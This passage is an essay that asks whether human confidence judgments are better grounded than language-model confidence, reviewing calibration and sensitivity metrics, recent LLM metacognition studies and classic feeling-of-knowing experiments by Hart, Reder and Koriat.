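# Are Human Confidence Judgments More Grounded Than Language Model Confidence?

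## The claim, and how it can be tested

Metacognition is judging one's own knowledge, memory or performance. A student does it when she decides she knows a chapter well enough to stop revising, and a witness does it when he tells the police he is fairly sure he recognizes a face. Psychologists mostly study it by asking people questions, asking how sure they are of each answer, and comparing their confidence with the share of answers they got right. Computer scientists now run the same kind of study on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by predicting text a small piece at a time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, dates its rise to 2023.

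Like a person, a language model can write "I'm not sure" or, if asked, give an answer a 70% chance of being right. Several recent authors argue that the resemblance is superficial because a person's uncertainty comes from understanding the world, while a model's is a by-product of its training. If they are right, human confidence is the obvious standard for models. But psychologists have found that people infer their confidence from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and these cues can be misleading. The claim about people therefore needs testing as much as the claim about models.

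### Two statements of the claim

Kejriwal (2026) gives the most compact version of the claim in *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems*. He holds that people assign uncertainty through grounded, causal understanding, while models assign it by minimizing risk over their training data. He divides uncertainty into four kinds, according to whether a person or a machine has it and whether it stays internal or is communicated to someone else.

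| | Internal | Communicated |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Bayesian credence: a degree of belief that the person revises as evidence comes in | Hedges such as "probably" |
| Model | Frequentist risk: the average penalty for error over a body of data | Wording that training has fitted to people's preferences |

The last cell refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which people rate a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Kejriwal argues that when a model trained this way hedges, the reader takes the hedge for a report of belief, even though it doesn't come from anything like a belief.

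The two columns call for different evidence. *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (Ballon, April 2026) describes an experiment by Kejriwal and two colleagues that is related to the right-hand column. They had several models, including the now old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, attach percentages to 17 probability phrases, and compared the results with the percentages people attach. The two differed significantly on 13 of the phrases. For example, GPT-4 often put "likely" near four-fifths, while people put it near two-thirds. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites another comparison, in which models matched the typical human reading of such words reasonably well. Both comparisons concern vocabulary, and two people can mean different percentages by "likely" and still be equally good judges of what they know. The claim about grounding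 therefore depends on the left-hand column, where the entry for people, Bayesian credence, is itself an assumption about psychology.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further than Kejriwal. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in sights and social signals to a final judgment that reflects the person's values, and pair each with a stage of machine processing. At every stage they find a "fault line" where the two differ. One of the seven stages is metacognition. People, they write, monitor their uncertainty, notice likely errors, estimate their confidence and sometimes withhold judgment, and even young children can acknowledge not knowing something. Models, they argue, "lack metacognition entirely" and have no internal monitor for conflict, uncertainty or probable error. On their account,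 a model's "I'm not sure" is a linguistic construction with no internal signal behind it, and a model cannot withhold judgment because "LLMs must predict".

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors call the operations of human judgment slow, imperfect and biased. In their account, feedback keeps it in check. A person forms a belief, the world or other people or institutions contradict it, and the person revises it. For example, someone who is sure that a shop is open walks there and finds the door locked. A model gets no such feedback while generating text, and they see no place inside it where a claim could be tested or withdrawn.

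Much of their case depends on how a language model produces an answer. Software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network converts the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers that combine information from different positions in the text, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that ends the answer. In the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the network to lower the average of −log *p*, which is the risk in Kejriwal's phrase, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in a huge body of text.

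This penalty gives his claim some support but also limits it. Suppose that in the training text, the word "Canberra" follows a certain context in a fraction *q* of cases. A model that gives the word probability *p* incurs an average penalty of −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A well-trained model therefore tends towards accurate probabilities, but the frequencies they match are those of the text. Where most writers repeat a mistake, the model with the lowest penalty gives that mistake a high probability.

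Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe the whole process as a random walk over a graph of tokens, in which the model distinguishes likely continuations from unlikely ones but never true from false. Two steps in the argument are weak. First, a trained network can contain signals that correlate with truth even though nothing in the training penalty refers to truth, and experimenters have found such signals. Second, "must predict" conflates producing a token with committing to an answer. A model can abstain by predicting the words "I don't know". Whether models abstain at the right moments remains an open question. The paper's own research programme includes tests of this, and of when a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information or refuses.

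The paper also claims that Epistemia, its name for the condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation, persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and calibrated. No set of confidence scores could count against that claim. The paper's statements about monitoring and withholding can be tested, because they predict something about behaviour.

There is also evidence that a model's confidence can be more than a by-product. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes a method that trains confidence directly. The model gives a confidence estimate with each answer, and the reward penalizes both confident wrong answers and needlessly doubtful right ones. On a model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning had made calibration worse. The new reward substantially improved it without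 reducing accuracy, in tests that included six datasets from outside the training. This confidence still comes from training, but the training targets it directly, and the penalty for confident errors provides some of the correction that the locked door gives a person.

### A reply, and a dispute over definitions

Cabitza and Colombo (2026) reply directly in *Beyond Epistemia*. They accept the warning that fluent text can pass for knowledge, and agree that no plausible account of present models makes them knowers comparable to human beings. But they object that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the retrieval tools, interfaces, users and organizations that surround it in practice. Much of the reported gap therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. Cabitza and Colombo add that the comparison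 idealizes people, who often express poorly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgment when the evidence calls for restraint. Where human knowledge is reliable, it is often because written records, replication, hostile review and other practices catch individual error.

The reply does not show that individual people and models are alike, but it does mean that a fair test must compare a person working alone with a model working alone, or give both their supports. A person who answers a quiz question from a private hunch is working without supports such as peer review.

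*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) goes further in the same direction, treating the failure to track how well supported a thought is as common to people and language models. On this view, people mistake their representations of the world for facts, and models trained on human text learn to express memory, inference and speculation in the same smooth style. The paper presents this more as a framework than a finding, and concedes that the evidence is weaker for models than for people.

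Part of the disagreement is over the word "metacognition". Liu and colleagues found no settled definition of it for language models, and they list studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether models have it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses an undemanding definition that researchers also apply to animals: a system monitors itself if some internal signal distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Under that definition, the claim that models "lack metacognition entirely" is empirical and easy to refute. Steyvers and Peters describe a more demanding definition, which requires a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental state that produced the answer. Researchers typically think human confidence involves such a representation, but models may not form one unless a prompt calls for it, so a model could meet Cacioli's definition and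 fail this one.

### Four meanings of "grounded"

"Grounded" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean at least four things, and each can be tested in both people and models.

**Accuracy.** Confidence is grounded if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if its level matches how often the answers are right. This meaning is the easiest to measure, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to rely on. Poor results need careful interpretation because, as Steyvers and Peters point out, apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy given the consequences of errors. For example, a doctor who dreads missing a tumour may understate her confidence that a scan is clear.

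The relevance test requires confidence to rest on information that bears on whether the answer is true. Kejriwal's phrase "causal understanding" falls under this test. An answerer can pass the accuracy test by luck. Suppose an exam's questions run from easy to hard, and a student is more confident near the beginning. Her confidence tracks her accuracy well, even though a question's position has no bearing on whether her answer is true. If the questions were shuffled, the tracking would disappear. Philosophers call it epistemic luck when a belief is true by accident, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that act correctly through mechanisms unconnected with the explanations they give. Relevance comes in degrees, since a cue such as familiarity with a topic is often a fair guide to knowledge. Experiments are informative when they separate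 a cue from the truth and measure which one confidence follows.

**Self-information.** Suppose a woman is 80% sure of an answer only because she knows that most people get that question right. Her confidence may track accuracy, and it rests on something relevant, but anyone else could have made the same estimate. For Steyvers and Peters, the mark of introspection is privileged access, which means better access to one's own thoughts than to other people's. To test for it, an experimenter gives an outsider the same question and answer and asks them to predict whether the answer is right. If the outsider does as well as the answerer, the test gives no evidence that the answerer's confidence draws on private information. When the answerer is a model, the outsider can be another model that is given the text but has no access to the first model's internal workings.

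**Correction** is the meaning closest to the feedback loop in which outcomes show whether a judgment was right. Confidence should fall when good evidence counts against an answer, rise when good evidence supports it, and stay the same when the feedback contains no information. Willingness to change is not enough, since someone could abandon a right answer just because a stranger frowned.

| Test | Result that would support the claim | Result that would count against it |
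|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On the same questions, people's confidence fits their accuracy better than models' confidence fits theirs | Models match or beat people |
| Relevance | A change with no bearing on the truth moves models' confidence and leaves people's alone | Such a change moves people's confidence as well, or leaves models' alone |
| Self-information | People predict their own success better than an informed outsider can, and models do not | Outsiders do as well as people do about themselves, or models also beat outsiders |
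| Correction | People respond to informative feedback and ignore empty feedback, and models fail to tell the two apart | Empty feedback moves people too, or models do tell them apart |

The claim compares humans with models, so a poor result for models alone cannot establish it. Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing another. The exam student, for example, passes for accuracy but fails for relevance. Anyone who infers that a model's confidence must be useless because it rests on irrelevant cues, or that a person's confidence must rest on insight because it is useful, has switched between meanings of "grounded" without saying so.

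### Three ways of reading a model's confidence

Researchers usually measure a person's confidence by asking how confident they are. They have three methods for measuring a model's confidence, and the same model's confidence can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which method they choose.

*Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. Since multiplying many probabilities makes long answers look doubtful, researchers often average the logarithms instead. Cacioli does so with the formula (1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ), where *L* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability of each token given those before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36, but its average logarithm corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.6. The measure is continuous and comes directly from the process that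 generated the answer. However, it depends on wording. Even when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it may spread that probability over several ways of phrasing it, and Cacioli calls the measure one of fluency. In a variant that gets closer to measuring truth, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of "true" as against "false".

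*Sampling agreement* measures confidence without access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often it gives the same answer. If it answers "Canberra" nine times out of ten, the method assigns that answer a confidence of 90%. More careful versions treat differently worded answers as the same if they have the same meaning. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

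*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase the model gives when someone asks how sure it is. It is the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees, and the most direct counterpart of a human confidence rating. It is also coarse. Cacioli cites a study in which more than 78% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Steyvers and Peters report that token-based measures consistently tend to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. A model with poor stated confidence may therefore still have information about its accuracy that it fails to express. Experimenters can also measure people's confidence indirectly, for instance by timing their responses, but they can't get anything like token probabilities from a person.

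### Calibration and sensitivity

"Confidence tracks accuracy" can refer to either of two properties, and an answerer can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. With perfect calibration, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level.

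For example, two answerers might each get seven of ten questions right. Answerer A reports 90% confidence in every answer. Answerer B reports 80% confidence in the seven right answers and 40% in the three wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. A's answers form a single group, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so A's ECE is 0.20. B's answers form two groups. Every answer in the group with confidence 0.80 is right, a gap of 0.20, and every answer in the group with confidence 0.40 is wrong, a gap of 0.40. Weighting the gaps by group size gives B an ECE of 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.26.

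A common measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. All of A's pairs are ties, so A scores 0.5, which is chance level. In all of B's pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, so B scores 1, the maximum.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
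|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 0.26 | 1 |

B therefore has the worse ECE, even though a listener could use B's confidence to identify exactly which answers to discard, which is impossible with A's. Anyone who knows A's record can lower every 90% to 70%, which brings the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. Rescaling B's figures to 100% and 0% would also bring B's ECE to zero, making B both calibrated and sensitive. An outsider can thus supply calibration from a track record, but no rescaling can make A's identical ratings sensitive. Sensitivity is more informative than calibration about what an answerer knows of its own answers.

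AUROC depends partly on how hard the task is, because wild guesses are easier to recognize as errors than near misses. Psychologists devised meta-d′ to deal with this problem in tasks with two alternatives, such as deciding whether a word was on a list. In these tasks, d′ measures how well a person tells the two alternatives apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If a person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means the confidence ratings reflect only part of the information that went into the decisions. Liu and colleagues describe this ratio as a measure of metacognitive efficiency, because it compares the sensitivity of the confidence ratings with performance on the task.

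M-ratios cannot be used to compare people with models that answer open-ended factual questions, because such questions do not offer two alternatives to tell apart and so give no d′ to divide by. Cacioli computed M-ratios for such models in an early version of his paper but later withdrew the results. Using "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives does not help, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio is near 1 for any model. The small differences that remained between models followed the relative spread of confidence on right and wrong answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), and so had little to do with efficiency. Cacioli now instead reports the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, an information-theoretic measure that does not require two alternatives. In his data, it ranks the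 models exactly as AUROC does.

Cacioli's revised study of July 2026 covers 224,000 answers from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of trivia questions, the AUROC of token probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Llama-3-8B-Base, the least accurate model, had the highest value, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the most accurate, had the lowest. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest token probability, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the Llama model and from 63% to 80% for Gemma. Even these small models, which are far behind the current frontier, meet the undemanding definition of self-monitoring.

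An earlier version had also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. That finding no longer held on the second set of questions after Cacioli repaired the program that marked the answers. The program had rejected many correct answers because they came inside a longer sentence, and human markers found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Measured sensitivity always depends on how the answers are marked, so when a wordy model is compared with a person who writes a single name, a marking program can create a difference that has nothing to do with confidence.

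## Feeling of knowing: people judging answers they cannot recall

A person who cannot remember an actor's name may still be sure that she would recognize it in a list. Psychologists call this sense of knowing an answer one cannot recall the *feeling of knowing*. Its most intense form is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which she feels she is about to recall the name. The feeling is a useful test of whether human confidence is grounded, because she has no answer in front of her to assess. If she is right about what she knows, that may seem to show that she can look into her own memory.

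Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, supported that idea with two experiments, in which 22 and 16 people predicted whether they would recognize items they could not recall. Their predictions were relatively accurate. Most later researchers have kept his sequence of a recall attempt, a judgment and a recognition test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, added two other tests, in which people relearned the missing answer or tried to identify it when it flashed briefly on a screen. Their judgments also predicted success on these tests, though far from perfectly.

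Hart's explanation is known as the trace-access view. A trace is the record that learning something leaves in memory. Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether a trace is present, separately from the process that retrieves it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned. It would also make the feeling of knowing very strongly grounded, because the feeling would come from the knowledge itself.

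### Familiar questions

In 1987 Lynne Reder proposed the cue-familiarity account, which gives the feeling of knowing a different basis. If the words of a question seem familiar enough, the person reading it gets an early feeling that she knows the answer and starts to search her memory for it. If they don't, she may say "I don't know" without searching. This early feeling doesn't depend on whether the answer is in her memory.

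Experimenters test the account by priming, which means exposing people to some of a question's words in advance. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) describes how Reder did this. Her participants first judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general knowledge questions. The earlier exposure raised people's quick feelings of knowing without a matching rise in their ability to recall or recognize the answers.

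Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, found the same with arithmetic. Participants saw a problem and quickly judged whether they already knew the answer or would need to work it out. The more often they had seen the parts of a problem, the more often they chose "know". For example, practice with 25 + 39 made people more likely to think they knew 25 × 39, a problem they had not seen in the experiment. Reder and Ritter concluded that this quick feeling does not come only from starting to recall the answer.

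Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people study pairs of words so that they could later recall the second word, the target, from the first, the cue. People had already seen half of the cues in a task where they rated how pleasant words were. They also had to produce some of the targets themselves and only read the others. Producing a target made people more likely to recall it later but didn't change their feeling of knowing. Seeing a cue in advance raised the feeling without improving recall. This is a problem for the trace-access view, because if the feeling came from detecting the target in memory, strengthening that memory should raise it. The difference between cues and targets was less clear in a third experiment with general knowledge questions, where priming either the question or the answer raised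 the feeling.

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) gave people two lists of word pairs, one after the other. When the second list reused cues from the first, people who failed to recall a target felt surer that they knew it. Reusing targets had no such effect. But Koriat and Levy-Sadot point out that in one of these experiments, priming the cues also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong. The familiar cues could therefore have strengthened the feeling of knowing by bringing more to mind, not only by seeming familiar.

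### What comes to mind

Koriat based the rival account, accessibility, on that possibility in 1993. On this account, the feeling comes from the search for the answer. Even a failed search usually turns up fragments, such as a first letter, a similar-sounding name or the occasion when the person last heard the name. She cannot directly check whether these fragments belong to the right answer, so she extrapolates from how many there are and how easily they come. If nothing comes to mind now, she expects that nothing will come to mind tomorrow.

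Earlier experiments had found that people have a stronger feeling of knowing when they can recall more of the correct answer. Koriat objected that this finding explained little, because people who could tell which of their fragments were correct would already have the access to memory that needed explaining. The informative prediction was that wrong fragments should also raise the feeling. He had people memorize four-letter strings, such as TLBN, and later report as many letters as they could, without forcing them to guess. They then judged how likely they were to recognize the full string. The feeling rose with the number of both correct and incorrect letters. When the number of letters was the same, the feeling was stronger in people who had started to answer sooner.

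Koriat measured how well the feeling predicted recognition with a statistic called gamma. It is calculated from pairs of items in which the person recognized one, missed the other, and had a stronger feeling about one of the two. Gamma is the share of those pairs in which the stronger feeling went with the recognized item, minus the share in which it went with the missed one. It is 1 if the stronger feeling always went with the recognized item, 0 at chance, and −1 if it always went with the missed one. AUROC measures the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it counts ties as half and gamma leaves them out. In Koriat's first experiment, the average gamma with recognition was 0.55 for the feeling and 0.58 for the number of letters the person reported, whether or not they were correct. The letter count therefore predicted recognition as well as the person's own feeling did.

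### Questions that bring the wrong answer to mind

Nonsense strings are very different from ordinary knowledge, and people rarely recall more wrong letters than right ones. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) had suggested a way around both problems. They gave 62 word definitions to 56 people and found that definitions differ in how well they elicit the right word and, separately, in how strong an initial feeling of knowing they evoke. Some questions should therefore reliably make people feel that they know the answer when they do not.

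Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, deliberately mixed such questions with ordinary ones. He gave 36 psychology students 95 questions, each with a one-word answer. In the first booklet, they wrote the answer if they knew it. Whether or not they had written an answer, they then estimated their chance of picking the right one out of four options, on a scale from 25% (pure guessing) to 100%. In the second booklet, they saw the four options and picked one.

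He gave each question two scores. Its accessibility was the percentage of students who wrote any answer. Its *output-bound accuracy* was the percentage of those answers that were right. When asked who the first Roman emperor was, 14 of the 36 students wrote a name and none wrote Augustus, so the question had an accessibility of 39% and an output-bound accuracy of zero. Six students offered an original surname for Bob Dylan and all six wrote Zimmerman, so that question had an accessibility of 17% and an output-bound accuracy of 100%.

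Students felt much surer that they would recognize the answer when they had written one, even a wrong one. They put their chance of recognizing it at 95% on average when they had written the right answer, 84% when they had written a wrong one and 59% when they had left a blank. Koriat also compared two sets of 37 questions. In both sets, about 54% of the answers students gave were right, but an average of 25% of students answered each question in one set and 65% in the other. Students who could not answer a question felt surer of recognizing the answer when the question came from the set that more students answered, but they were not reliably better at recognizing it (50% against 44%).

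Over all 95 questions, the average gamma between feeling of knowing and recognition was 0.49, and all 36 students did better on the questions they felt surer about, which replicates Hart's finding. Koriat then separated the 52 questions that had drawn mostly right answers from the 37 that had drawn mostly wrong ones, which he called deceptive. Gamma was 0.69 for the ordinary questions and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the deceptive ones. When students felt surest about deceptive questions, they predicted a 94% chance of picking the right answer but did so 31% of the time.

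This analysis is partly circular, because the same written answers were used both to sort the questions and to calculate the correlations. Koriat therefore repeated it using only the blanks, so that the answers of students who had responded were used to predict the feelings of those who had not. Gamma was 0.50 for ordinary questions and again −0.05 for deceptive ones. A gamma near zero could also mean that students were guessing on the test, since no feeling can predict the outcome of a guess, but guessing less easily explains the size of their overconfidence.

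In a second experiment, 30 other students had five seconds to rate their feeling of knowing for each question and later chose between two answers. For deceptive questions, a stronger feeling went with a lower chance of being right (gamma = −0.18), and gamma was negative for 24 of the 30 students. Koriat had matched the ordinary and deceptive questions for accessibility, and they produced almost identical feelings of knowing, 76.1% and 76.4%. Yet students later recognized 73% of the answers to the ordinary questions and only 44% of the answers to the deceptive ones. Questions that bring almost nothing to mind produced a much weaker feeling, 59%, even though recognition was as poor as for the deceptive questions.

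These analyses assume that if a question draws many answers from some people, it leaves many fragments in the minds of others. A third experiment tested this directly by having eighteen students write down whatever they could retrieve about the answers they failed to recall. Students reported 0.38 fragments per question for both ordinary and deceptive questions, and 0.17 for low-accessibility questions. The fragments were more often correct for ordinary questions, but there were so few of them that this comparison is shaky.

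Two results leave some room for the trace-access view. First, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, as they would be if they had some direct sense of accuracy. Koriat's alternative explanation is that right answers come to mind more easily and students responded to that ease. Consistent with this, students under time pressure produced more answers to ordinary questions than to deceptive ones. Second, in the third experiment, when students who had recalled no answer to a deceptive question then chose the wrong option, they marked it as the one they had been looking for 54% of the time. These students may have once learned the wrong name, in which case a monitor could have correctly detected a trace of it. But people could learn from such a monitor only that they had stored something, not that they knew the answer.

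### Familiarity first, then search

Koriat and Levy-Sadot argued that familiarity and accessibility both contribute to the feeling of knowing, in sequence. In their account, familiarity produces the early feeling and determines whether a search begins, and what the search turns up then adds to the feeling. One group of Israeli participants had to name the US state that contains Yale University. No one gave the right answer, and 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who wrote nothing put their chance of recognizing the answer at 45%, but only 8% of them did. Another group had to name the state that contains the College of William and Mary. Nobody answered, and the feeling of knowing was appropriately weak. Both groups knew the names of plenty of American states, but only Yale was familiar enough to start them searching through those names.

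They tested this with sets of four questions. One set asked who composed the music and who did the choreography for *Swan Lake*, and the same for a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can name several composers but hardly any choreographers, so the sets varied the number of candidate answers people could think of separately from how familiar the ballet was. Logically, having more candidates should make people less sure of finding the right one.

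Forty students each answered half of the 72 questions. They put their chance of recognizing the answer at 49% when the subject was familiar and 33% when it was not. They also gave higher estimates for questions with many candidate answers than for questions with few, 45% against 38%. Most of that difference came from the familiar subjects, as expected if familiarity acts as a gate. The pattern was the same in the eight sets of questions whose answers nobody recalled. This is evidence against explaining it by access to a memory trace of the answer, even though students recalled slightly more correct answers in the group of questions with the strongest feelings of knowing.

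The timing fitted the proposal less well. In a second experiment, 60 students decided for each question whether their later answer should count, with a point gained if it was right and lost if it was wrong. Half decided as soon as they had read the question and half after ten seconds. The students who decided quickly chose to be scored on 48% of the questions with many candidates and 35% of those with few, although accessibility should have mattered little to them if it enters only after a search. A smaller effect of the same kind remained when another 20 students cut their decision time to 1.7 seconds. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggested that merely reading a question sets off some associations before any deliberate search. They added this explanation after seeing the data, so the evidence that both cues matter is stronger than the evidence that they act in a strict order.

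The students also bet poorly. In the first betting group, they later chose correctly between the two options 45% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and did no better on the questions they had chosen to be scored on. The questions were so hard that they could hardly have won much, but students who accurately judged that they didn't know the answers would have declined to be scored.

### Why a rule that ignores accuracy usually works

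The feeling of knowing can be predictive even if people base it on how much comes to mind, right or wrong. Koriat explains this with a deliberately crude rule. A person predicts that she will get a question right if any reasonable answer comes to mind, and wrong if none does. The rule works better when a larger share of what comes to mind is correct.

Suppose she applies it to 100 ordinary questions and 100 deceptive ones. On each list, she thinks of an answer to 60 questions and of none to the other 40. She later takes a test with four options per question. She chooses the answer she thought of earlier if she had one, and otherwise guesses, with a one in four chance of being right. The only difference between the lists is that 80% of the answers she thinks of are right on the ordinary list and 20% on the deceptive list.

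| | Ordinary list | Deceptive list |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where she predicts success | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers among these | 48 (80%) | 12 (20%) |
| Questions where she predicts failure | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers among these | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) |
| Gamma | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.47 |

She follows the same rule on both lists and feels equally confident about them, but her confidence predicts her accuracy well on one and slightly worse than chance on the other. If someone mixed the two lists together, she would be right on 50% of the questions where she predicted success and 25% of the rest. Gamma would be 0.50, and she would look like a reasonable judge of her own knowledge.

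The rule helps as long as the answers that come to mind are right more often than guesses are. On Koriat's deceptive questions, an average of 18.5% of the answers people gave were correct. This is a little below the 25% expected from guessing on his four-option test and far below the 50% expected on his two-option test. The rule therefore implies a correlation near zero in the first experiment and a clearly negative one in the second. Koriat found both, although the time limit in the second experiment may also have contributed to its result.

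Outside the laboratory, people mostly meet questions like those on the ordinary list. Deceptive questions are unusual, and Koriat had to search for them. Someone who has learned a fact tends to recall it or correct pieces of it, while someone who hasn't tends to draw a blank. Across the ordinary questions in Koriat's second experiment, the number of students who gave any answer correlated 0.92 with the number who gave the right one. Across the deceptive questions, it correlated 0.94 with the number of wrong answers.

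The accuracy of people's judgments about their memory is, in his words, "a by-product of the accuracy of memory itself". The feeling of knowing therefore does not support the contrast that critics draw between human confidence and a language model's uncertainty, which they say is only a by-product of training.

### How grounded is the feeling?

The feeling of knowing is fairly accurate, but its accuracy depends on the questions. On the half of the 95 questions that each of Koriat's students felt surer about, they predicted 96% success and achieved 68%, so they were sensitive but overconfident. On the ordinary questions alone, they were close to perfectly calibrated. Because changing the mix of questions can change people's scores this much, a human score from one quiz is weak evidence of how people compare with a model that took a different one.

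The evidence most damaging to a strong version of the claim is that irrelevant cues can raise people's confidence. Having recently seen the number 25 made people more confident that they knew 25 × 39, and the abundance of composers made them more confident that they could identify a particular one, though neither is a reason to think they could. People also don't appear to weigh the fragments they retrieve as evidence. In Koriat's second experiment, deceptive questions that had drawn four or more different wrong answers produced the same feeling of knowing (78%) as those that had drawn three or fewer. A person with the Bayesian credences that Kejriwal ascribes to people should become less sure when the candidate answers conflict. Koriat limits his conclusion to early judgments and expects people to consider the content of what they retrieve if they have longer to think.

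People also use cues that are plainly relevant. In *Recalled aspects of original encoding strategies influence episodic feelings of knowing*, participants learned pairs of unrelated words by forming a mental image linking the two. Those who later forgot the second word but remembered the image felt much surer that they would recognize the word. Remembering the image also accounted for some of the feeling's accuracy. In *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*, Ackerman (2019) accepts that people cannot directly read the quality of their own mental processes, but concludes from a review of the research that ease of thinking is a valid cue overall. Hartin and colleagues (2016) give the example of a child who is asked whether she knows what a "zav" is. If she says yes only when the word sounds familiar or a meaning comes to mind, she will occasionally be wrong but right in most circumstances.

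Accessibility can reasonably be called a kind of grounding because, unlike a question's position in an exam, it is connected with what a person knows. Learning a fact leaves a memory, which both brings fragments to mind and helps the person recognize the answer later. The connection is reliable in the conditions in which people normally use it. But this grounding is weaker than what Kejriwal calls causal understanding. The person need not understand why the cue works, and she gets no warning when it stops working, as the deceptive questions show. If reliable cues count as grounding for people, they should also count for language models, some of whose internal signals reflect familiarity too. The disagreement would then be about how reliable each set of cues is, and on which questions.

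Koriat concluded that people have no privileged access to their memories beyond what they can retrieve. This does not settle the test of self-information, because what a person retrieves is itself private until she reports it. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) came closer to that test by comparing people with informed outsiders. After failing to answer some general knowledge questions, 168 students ranked those questions by how strongly they felt they knew the answers. Each student then took one of four tests of memory for those answers. The experimenters tried to predict each student's results in three ways.

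| Basis of the prediction | Average gamma with the student's later performance |
|---|---|
| How many other people can recall the answer | 0.38 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 |
| The average feeling of knowing of other people who failed to recall the answer | 0.12 |

A stranger with a table of how hard each question is could therefore predict a student's performance on the two recognition tests better than the student could, but had no such advantage in predicting how well the student relearned the answers. Inconsistent judgment does not explain the stranger's advantage, since students who made the same comparisons twice gave the same response 83% of the time. A student's own feeling of knowing predicted her performance better than other people's feelings did, so it must have contained personal information, perhaps about which courses she had taken. It also predicted performance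 better than difficulty did among questions that were about equally hard, with a gamma of 0.34 compared with 0.08. People therefore have information about themselves that an outsider lacks, but they fail to combine it with the more useful fact that some questions are hard for everyone.

The experiments hardly address how people respond to correction, because researchers tried, not always successfully, to exclude feedback. Koriat noticed that in the usual procedure the experimenter moves on after a right answer and asks for a feeling of knowing only after a wrong answer or a blank, so attentive participants can tell when they have made a mistake. He imagines a woman who is torn between two cities, names one and learns that it is wrong. She can now be quite certain that she knows the answer. That would be a sensible response to informative feedback, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether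 people would respond as sensibly to uninformative feedback.

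## Confidence from agreement among one's own candidate answers

People can sometimes judge the accuracy of answers they have given even when it is hard to see how. In 1975 Koriat showed people pairs of opposites from foreign languages, such as *chou* and *mei*, and asked which word meant "beautiful" and which "ugly". Participants had never heard of some of the languages. They matched 58.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because certain sounds suggest certain meanings to people everywhere. They could also partly tell which of their matches were correct. They were right on 54% of the matches they rated as wild guesses and 66% of those they felt surest about.

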